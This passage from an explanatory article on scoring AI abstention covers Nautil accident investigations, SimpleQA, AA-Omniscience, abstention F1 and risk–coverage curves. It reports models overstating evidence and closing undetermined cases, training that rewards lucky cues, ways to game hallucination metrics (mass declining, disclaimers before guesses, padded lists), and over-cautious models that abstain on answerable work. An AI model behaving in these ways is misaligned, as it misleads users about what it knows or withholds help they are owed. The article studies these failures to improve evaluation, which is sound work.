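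On NQ-Open, even the checker scored lower than always abstaining would have. At a threshold of 0.85, 34% of the answers it released were wrong, when at most 15% should have been. The checker still ranked answers better than the original confidence did, but the calibration from TriviaQA no longer held. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. In a review of 150 responses, a person working with ChatGPT judged 40 answers correct that exact matching had marked wrong. After those corrections, the checker's NQ-Open score was −0.4, too close to zero to show whether it did better or worse than always abstaining.

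### Closing an investigation or leaving it open

In all these tests, the model either knows a short fact or doesn't, whereas an investigator has to judge whether a body of evidence establishes a cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents Nautil, a dataset built from 731 investigations of aircraft, rail and marine accidents, chemical incidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model starts with an opening record and the titles of the other items, requests items over up to 15 turns, and ends with "case closed" or "case not closed". Every case in MINT has an answer, but in Nautil the correct outcome may be that the cause is undetermined.

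The main test uses 64 cases with official reports, which determined a cause in 23 cases and left it undetermined in 41. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the frontier model in the comparison, identified the right cause in 84% of cases. But 91% of its answers overstated the evidence, presenting as established what the evidence only suggested, and it closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. In one of these, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees, and the official report found a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini identified the loss of power and wrote that its cause could not be determined, but still closed the case.

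#### Three tests

**Closure accuracy** is the average of how often the model closes cases it should close and how often it leaves the others open. A model can score well without reading any evidence, because the source of a case largely predicts its outcome. Reports from the four transport and chemical-safety boards usually identify a cause, while most of the dataset's cases from the US aviation and vehicle-safety agencies do not. A rule that closes every board case and leaves the rest open gets 18 of the 23 closed cases right (78.3%) and 36 of the 41 open ones (87.8%), for a score of 83.0. Bi and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy within each source. The rule gives the same verdict for every case from a source, so it gets all of one kind right and all of the other wrong, and scores 50.

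**Evidence dependence** tests whether the model stops closing a case when the evidence for the conclusion is removed. The researchers take a case in which a cause was found and remove the items that support that conclusion. In a control version, they remove the same number of other items. Both versions have the same source, question and amount of evidence, so none of these can explain a difference in how often the model closes them.

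The file for one case, on side air bags, includes thousands of warranty claims, a record of a campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. The official finding is that faulty connectors can deactivate the air bag. A model trained on Nautil closed the case when two unrelated items were removed from the file. When the repair campaign record and the crash tests were removed instead, it left the case open, noting that warranty claims only suggest a component problem. The untrained model closed that second version on the warranty claims alone.

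For **conclusion quality**, another language model completes a checklist. It checks whether the cause is right, whether the answer overstates the evidence, and whether the claims cite items that the model being trained has read. For open cases, it also checks whether that model names the missing evidence.

#### What each stage of training changed

The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, which had been given the official outcomes. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correctly deciding whether to close and −1 for deciding incorrectly, with small deductions for faults such as citing items the model had not read.

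| Model | Closure accuracy | Within each source | Closed, control version | Closed, key evidence removed | Answers that overstate | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 49.9 | 48.2 | 93% | 87% | 97% | 3% |
| After imitation | 69.2 | 60.4 | 52% | 26% | 35% | 43% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 74.1 | 77% | 61% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3 | 77.0 | 100% | 93% | 91% | 9% |
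| Source-only rule | 83.0 | 50.0 | – | – | – | – |

Imitation made the model restrained but hardly better at finding causes, which it got right in 56% of cases, up from 54%. It closed 26 percentage points fewer cases when the key evidence was missing than when it was present, while Gemini closed only 7 points fewer. The model also became too cautious, closing just 45% of the cases it should have closed.

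Reinforcement learning corrected that caution and raised closure accuracy from 69.2 to 83.3, but the decisions became less dependent on the evidence. Closures rose by 25 points when the key evidence was present and by 35 points when it was missing, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from 26 points to 16. In 20 cases where the removed facts did not seem to appear elsewhere in the file, the gap shrank from 23 points to 5. A reward for the final decision reinforces a correct decision equally whether it was based on the right evidence or a lucky cue. These samples are small, so the difference between the two training stages could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the final version of the model partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases, so its reported accuracy may be too high.

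When Bi and colleagues added the checklist to the reward for every response, to reward the quality of the conclusion, the model moved towards never closing a case. After ten training steps it closed only 17% of the cases it should have. They suggest that when every response in a group makes the wrong decision, the checklist still scores some higher than others, which can make the model less likely to close.

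Two parts of the imitation data seem to matter most: examples of open cases, and a running list that marks each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened. A model trained without the examples never left a case open. When the training data lacked the list, removing the key evidence from a case reduced closures by only 9 points. The list resembles a ranked list without probabilities, so this result is some evidence that keeping one can make a model's decision depend on the evidence. Asking the untrained model to keep the same list helped little, and 95% of its answers still overstated the evidence.

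The overstatement figures depend heavily on which model judges the answers. GPT-6 Sol, which also wrote the training examples, found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers and 35% of the imitation-trained model's. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55% of Gemini's and 11% of the imitation-trained model's. The trained models were poor at explaining their abstentions. After imitation, the model named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini did so every time.

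### What to ask of a model that is said to know when to abstain

A buyer should first ask for results that use the penalty they themselves would assign to a wrong answer, with coverage and selective risk reported together. If the product has a confidence setting, they should run the same questions at a low and a high setting. A setting that barely changes coverage gives the buyer little control. The seller should also say which questions it used to set the cut-off, because a buyer with different questions needs a new cut-off.

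The earlier test for excessive caution measures how many of the model's best guesses are right on questions it declined. The results are more useful when broken down by topic and difficulty, because an average can hide a severe failure on one type of question.

An auditor should also look for a rule that scores well without using the evidence, such as one based on the department that sent the case, the length of the file or the type of customer. If such a rule does nearly as well as the model, overall accuracy is weak evidence of the model's judgement, and the auditor needs results within each group that the rule distinguishes.

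For decisions that rest on documents, the evidence-removal test is the most informative test to repeat on the buyer's own cases. Someone who knows each case should mark the items that settle it and check that the same facts don't appear elsewhere in the file. The auditor then runs the model on a version of the file without those items and on a control. Both closure rates matter because the difference between them would be zero for a model that always closes cases and for one that never does. With 23 cases, the 95% interval for the 26-point drop ran from 9 to 43 points. An auditor would need about four times as many cases to halve the width of that interval.

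Finally, people should read a sample of the answers and abstentions. For each answer, they should check whether the cited items establish the claim or only suggest it. Ideally, two reviewers would do this without knowing which model wrote the answer. For each abstention, they should check whether it names a particular piece of evidence, whether that evidence is missing from the file, and whether finding it could change the decision.

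## How the option to abstain changes measured accuracy

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half. The first three rows of the table are the published results, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
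|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Net score per 100 questions at *L* = 1 | −51 | −4 |

Accuracy slightly favours o4-mini, but even a small penalty for wrong answers puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L* per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is about 0.04, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. Choosing o4-mini therefore makes sense only for someone who would accept about 25 extra wrong answers to gain one extra right answer.

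At *L* = 1, both models score below zero, so a program that always answered "unknown" would beat them. GPT-5-thinking-mini outscores that program only when *L* is below about 0.85, and o4-mini only when *L* is below 0.32.

### Telling caution from ignorance

GPT-5-thinking-mini may have been less accurate than the older model because it knew less, or because it declined questions it would have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues, who call the newer model GPT-5-mini, later separated the two explanations by rerunning both models with and without a note that errors carried no penalty and that the model should guess if unsure.

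| Model | Told to guess | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without the note came from declining questions. It got most of those questions wrong when it had to guess. The extra guesses added 5.8 correct answers and 55.9 wrong ones per 100 questions, so only about 9% of them were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the note. If a correct answer earns one point, declining those questions gives a higher score whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.10 points.

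Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, as the correct-or-not reward does in training, because "unknown" never earns a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty.

WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, may favour a false answer over an admission of uncertainty. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, an admission of uncertainty gets the same score as a faulty repair.

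### Stating the scoring in the question

An open rubric shows the model how many points a correct answer, an error and an abstention earn. Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces errors. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the average points per question for four frontier models on SimpleQA. At *L* = 0, this average equals accuracy.

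| Model | Consistency check | *L* = 0, scoring unstated | *L* = 1, scoring unstated | *L* = 0, scoring stated | *L* = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
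| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's measured accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. When the scoring was stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty tested.

At *L* = 0, errors carry no penalty, so abstaining has no benefit. The model instead used the check to choose the better of its two answers. The improvement there shows that a developer who knows the scoring can use a second answer either to detect doubtful cases or to improve the guess, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

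When errors lost points, the check was worthwhile even if the models didn't know about the penalty. At *L* = 1 with the penalty unstated, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. All four models also scored higher at *L* = 1 when they were told the penalty, with or without the check.

Telling the models about the penalty for errors also made the comparison between them fairer. Without the check, Claude had the lowest accuracy of the four when the scoring was unstated, but came second when the researchers deducted a point for each error. Once the models knew about the deduction, Claude came last again, because GPT-5 and Grok improved more. The unstated penalty had favored Claude for being cautious when the other models had not been told to be. Claude's accuracy also rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the researchers told it to guess, so its accuracy without that instruction had understated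 what it knew.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Without the check, they still abstained too little to avoid the negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is better evidence about the effects of scoring than about which model is best.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics differ from ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that follows stated penalties well may still misjudge how much an error matters to a user who hasn't said. Testing this would require scoring answers with unstated penalties that fit the situation. Scoring replies only as correct, wrong or abstained also leaves no place for hedged replies such as "I would guess Lisbon", which many users would find more helpful than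 a bare answer or a refusal.

### AA-Omniscience and its two measures

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark that deducts points for errors. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and models had to answer without searching. The prompt told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer but did not specify a penalty, so the rubric was only partly open.

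A grading model marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of each, the two main measures are

$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is the net score per 100 questions at *L* = 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. The table shows results from November 2025. The last two columns are estimated from the first two, ignoring partially correct answers.

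| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 56% |

A lower hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are more likely to be right. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because Haiku declined many more of the questions it couldn't answer. Their selective risk was about the same, so a user who received an answer had no more reason to trust Haiku. The rate is also a poor guide to how many questions a model answers correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released shortly afterwards, took first place on the index with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder, because it answered more questions correctly.

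Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. This is partly because the researchers used models' results to make sure the questions were difficult. On an easy set, the same program would come last. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0. By the estimates above, all four models in the table would also score above zero.

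### How a model can win by declining

A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by answering almost no questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards at one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) explains that it declined the vast majority of questions. The model's index was −1, while several models of similar size scored between −83 and −89. Together, the 1% rate and the index of −1 imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

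On the model's download page, a user asked whether it was a mistake that such a small model had a lower hallucination rate than the leading ones. OpenBMB, the Chinese lab that developed it, replied that small models can achieve this by refusing often, and that people should read the rate alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest approach, and it is reasonable for a model that knows so little about these topics. But a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable, since a program that always answered "unknown" would have a rate of 0%.

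Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model from the same lab, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right. Its hallucination rate was 22% and its index was −12. These figures imply about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, so roughly seven in ten of its answers were wrong despite the model's caution. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right and had an index of −53, which implies about 69 wrong answers per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point, MiniCPM5-2B scores higher than Qwen3.5 9B whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.16 points.

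The grading rules also let a model avoid penalties by admitting ignorance before it guesses. One of the examples that Jackson and colleagues give the grader is a question about who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model says it doesn't know the answer but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the response as not attempted because it begins with a disclaimer. The response would get the same mark if both names were wrong, so a model could put a disclaimer before every doubtful guess and still show users the guess.

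Partially correct answers also score zero. If the correct answer is 24.8, a response of "25" scores zero, while "28.0" loses a point. A model that can't recall the decimal is safer rounding than inventing one, and users would usually prefer the rounded answer. But with a less careful grader, a model could avoid errors by giving vague answers to everything.

### The standings in late 2026

The highest index score on the original questions rose from 5 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, scored by GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models scored lower on the new set because the questions were harder.

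At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed a different leader for each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (the former index) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

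These standings predate GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later that month.

From the published figures, we can estimate that Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong. Fable is therefore better when *L* is below about 0.5, and Carbon is better when it is above. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but its net score was not in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

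The leading models now score much higher at *L* = 1 than they would by always abstaining. At *L* = 9, Carbon would still score about 17 points per 100 questions, while Fable would lose about 130. But these models weren't told about a ninefold penalty when they answered or abstained, so telling them might change both scores.

### How much a leaderboard values restraint

Many readers see only a combined score, such as the average of nine evaluations described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of that score, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate). Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Models have to state their confidence in each HLE-Diamond answer, but the combined score counts only whether the answer is right.

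Abstention arguably deserves only a small weight in a general score. Artificial Analysis argues in its announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so an error there does less harm than one in a factual answer that nobody checks.

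The way the two parts combine is harder to defend. Out of a possible 15 points, a program that always abstained would earn 5, Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3. A correct answer can also lower the score. Suppose a model answers 68 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its 22 errors become a larger share of the questions it failed to answer correctly (22 of 31 instead of 22 of 32). Its contribution to the combined score falls from 8.36 points to 8.35.

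The loss is tiny, but a good measure should never fall because a model replaced an abstention with a correct answer. The net score avoids this problem because each correct answer adds the same amount, regardless of the model's other answers.

### Scoring abstention when some questions have no answer

On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, every question has an answer. When a test also includes unanswerable questions, it can check whether the model abstains on the right ones. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, reports three measures for this. Precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and F1 combines the two:

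$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, its abstentions have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80. A program that always abstains has perfect recall but a precision of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.67. If 80% of the questions are unanswerable, the model's F1 rises to 0.86, but the program's is now higher, at 0.89. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, so F1 scores from tests with different proportions of unanswerable questions aren't comparable.

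F1 also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right. A model could abstain on exactly the unanswerable questions, get every other question wrong, and still have a perfect F1. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on the answerable questions alongside F1.

### Scoring ranked lists

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the first *k* candidates in the model's list. In the earlier example of 100 city puzzles, the correct answer came first 45 times, second 21 times and third 10 times, so top-3 accuracy was 76%.

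Top-*k* accuracy gives the same credit for first place as for *k*th place. Reciprocal rank, described earlier, takes the order into account. Its average over the 100 puzzles is

$$\frac{45 \times 1 + 21 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 10 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{100} \approx 0.59$$

A longer list can raise both scores even if the model knows no more. Suppose software adds the same 17 famous ports to the end of every list without reading the clues, and they happen to include the answers to 12 of the 24 puzzles the model missed. Top-20 accuracy is then 88%, compared with 76% for the original lists. If those 12 answers are spread evenly over places 4 to 20, the mean reciprocal rank rises only from 0.59 to 0.60. Padding therefore raises reciprocal rank much less than it raises accuracy, but adding a candidate to the end of a list never lowers reciprocal rank.

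One remedy is to use the same *k* for every model and ignore later entries. Another is to deduct points for each entry. The 17 ports add 1,700 entries across the 100 puzzles, and 12 of those entries are correct, so each has a 0.7% chance of being right. With a deduction of 0.01 points per entry, the padding would lose 17 points and gain at most 12. A deduction also better reflects real use, where someone has to read or check each candidate.

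ITBench-AA, another of Artificial Analysis' evaluations, discourages padding differently. Models list the components responsible for a failure in a computer system, and the benchmark measures precision at full recall, which rewards lists that include every responsible component and few others. A list of five components that includes the single true cause has a precision of 0.20. The measure suits failures with several causes, but it is too strict if a user would be happy to check five components.

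Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. A program that ranks ten candidates at random has a top-3 accuracy of 30% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.29, and a model's scores are hard to interpret without this baseline. A fixed list of the most common answers is a better baseline, because a model can learn which answers are frequent without using the evidence in the question.

Top-*k* accuracy and reciprocal rank deduct nothing for a list that leaves out the answer, so a model can only gain by listing something instead of answering "unknown". When a model gives both a verdict and a list, it makes sense to score them separately, applying the error penalty to the verdict and the two ranking measures to the list, even on questions where the model abstained. A model that abstains but ranks the right city first or second gives the user much more information than one that abstains with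 an empty list.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows coverage and selective risk at every setting of the commitment threshold, whereas a single pair of figures describes only one setting. To draw the curve, researchers have the model answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, then sort the answers from most to least confident. They calculate the selective risk for the most confident answer alone, then for the top two, and so on through the full set.

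The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions. Model B can answer more of them correctly, but model A is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Coverage | Model A: right | Model A: selective risk | Model B: right | Model B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 5% | 15 | 25% |
| 40% | 35 | 13% | 29 | 28% |
| 60% | 47 | 22% | 42 | 30% |
| 80% | 55 | 31% | 54 | 33% |
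| 100% | 60 | 40% | 66 | 34% |

The two curves cross between 80% and 100% coverage. Someone who needs an answer to every question should choose B, and someone who can send doubtful questions elsewhere should choose A. Scoring with an error penalty leads to the same conclusion. If each model uses whichever of these five cut-offs gives it the highest score, or abstains on every question, B beats A by 66 points to 60 at *L* = 0, but A beats B by 34 to 32 at *L* = 1 and by 20 to 0 at *L* = 3.

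A flat curve means the model's confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. If A ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, its selective risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then climb to 40% at full coverage. Only the order of the confidence scores affects the curve, so a model can have a good curve and poor calibration.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the five levels in the table, the average is 22% for A and 30% for B. This average is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show where the curves cross, and it includes coverage levels that a particular user would never choose. For example, low risk at 20% coverage doesn't help an operator who must answer at least 90% of questions.

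The left end of the curve is also the least certain. Model A made one error in its 20 most confident answers, a sample so small that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. Sellers can exploit this by advertising a very low error rate at a coverage that looks good on one small test. The curve should show how many answers each point is based on.

If a model only answers or declines, without giving a confidence score, a single run yields one point on the risk-coverage curve, though changing the instructions can yield more. The two runs of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA have a selective risk of 57% at 37% coverage and 78% at 98% coverage. Both runs of o4-mini are close to full coverage, with a risk of about 80%, so they don't show how well o4-mini would choose which questions to answer if it had to decline more of them.

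### What a fair report should include

- **All the outcomes.** Give the number of questions and the percentages that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly, answered partially and declined. Readers can work out coverage, selective risk and the net score at any penalty from these.
- **The instructions.** Quote what the model was told about abstaining and scoring, since a single added sentence moved GPT-5-mini's coverage from 37% to 98%.
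- **Scores at several penalties.** Show results at, for example, *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9, with the penalty stated in the question. Include the zero that constant abstention would earn.
- **Accuracy when the model has to guess.** This shows how much it knows, and the same run supplies the earlier test for excessive caution.
- **The risk–coverage curve.** Mark any recommended cut-off on it. If users will see the probabilities, add a calibration measure such as the Brier score.
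- **List quality and list length.** Report top-1 accuracy, top-*k* accuracy at a fixed *k*, mean reciprocal rank and the average number of candidates. Give the same figures for a fixed list of common answers.
- **The mix of questions.** State how many have no answer, and break the results down by topic. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Include the score of a simple rule that ignores the evidence, like the source-only rule for accident reports.
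- **The grading rules.** Explain how the grader treats partial answers, guesses with a disclaimer and "unknown" verdicts with a list attached, and how often people who checked a sample agreed with it.
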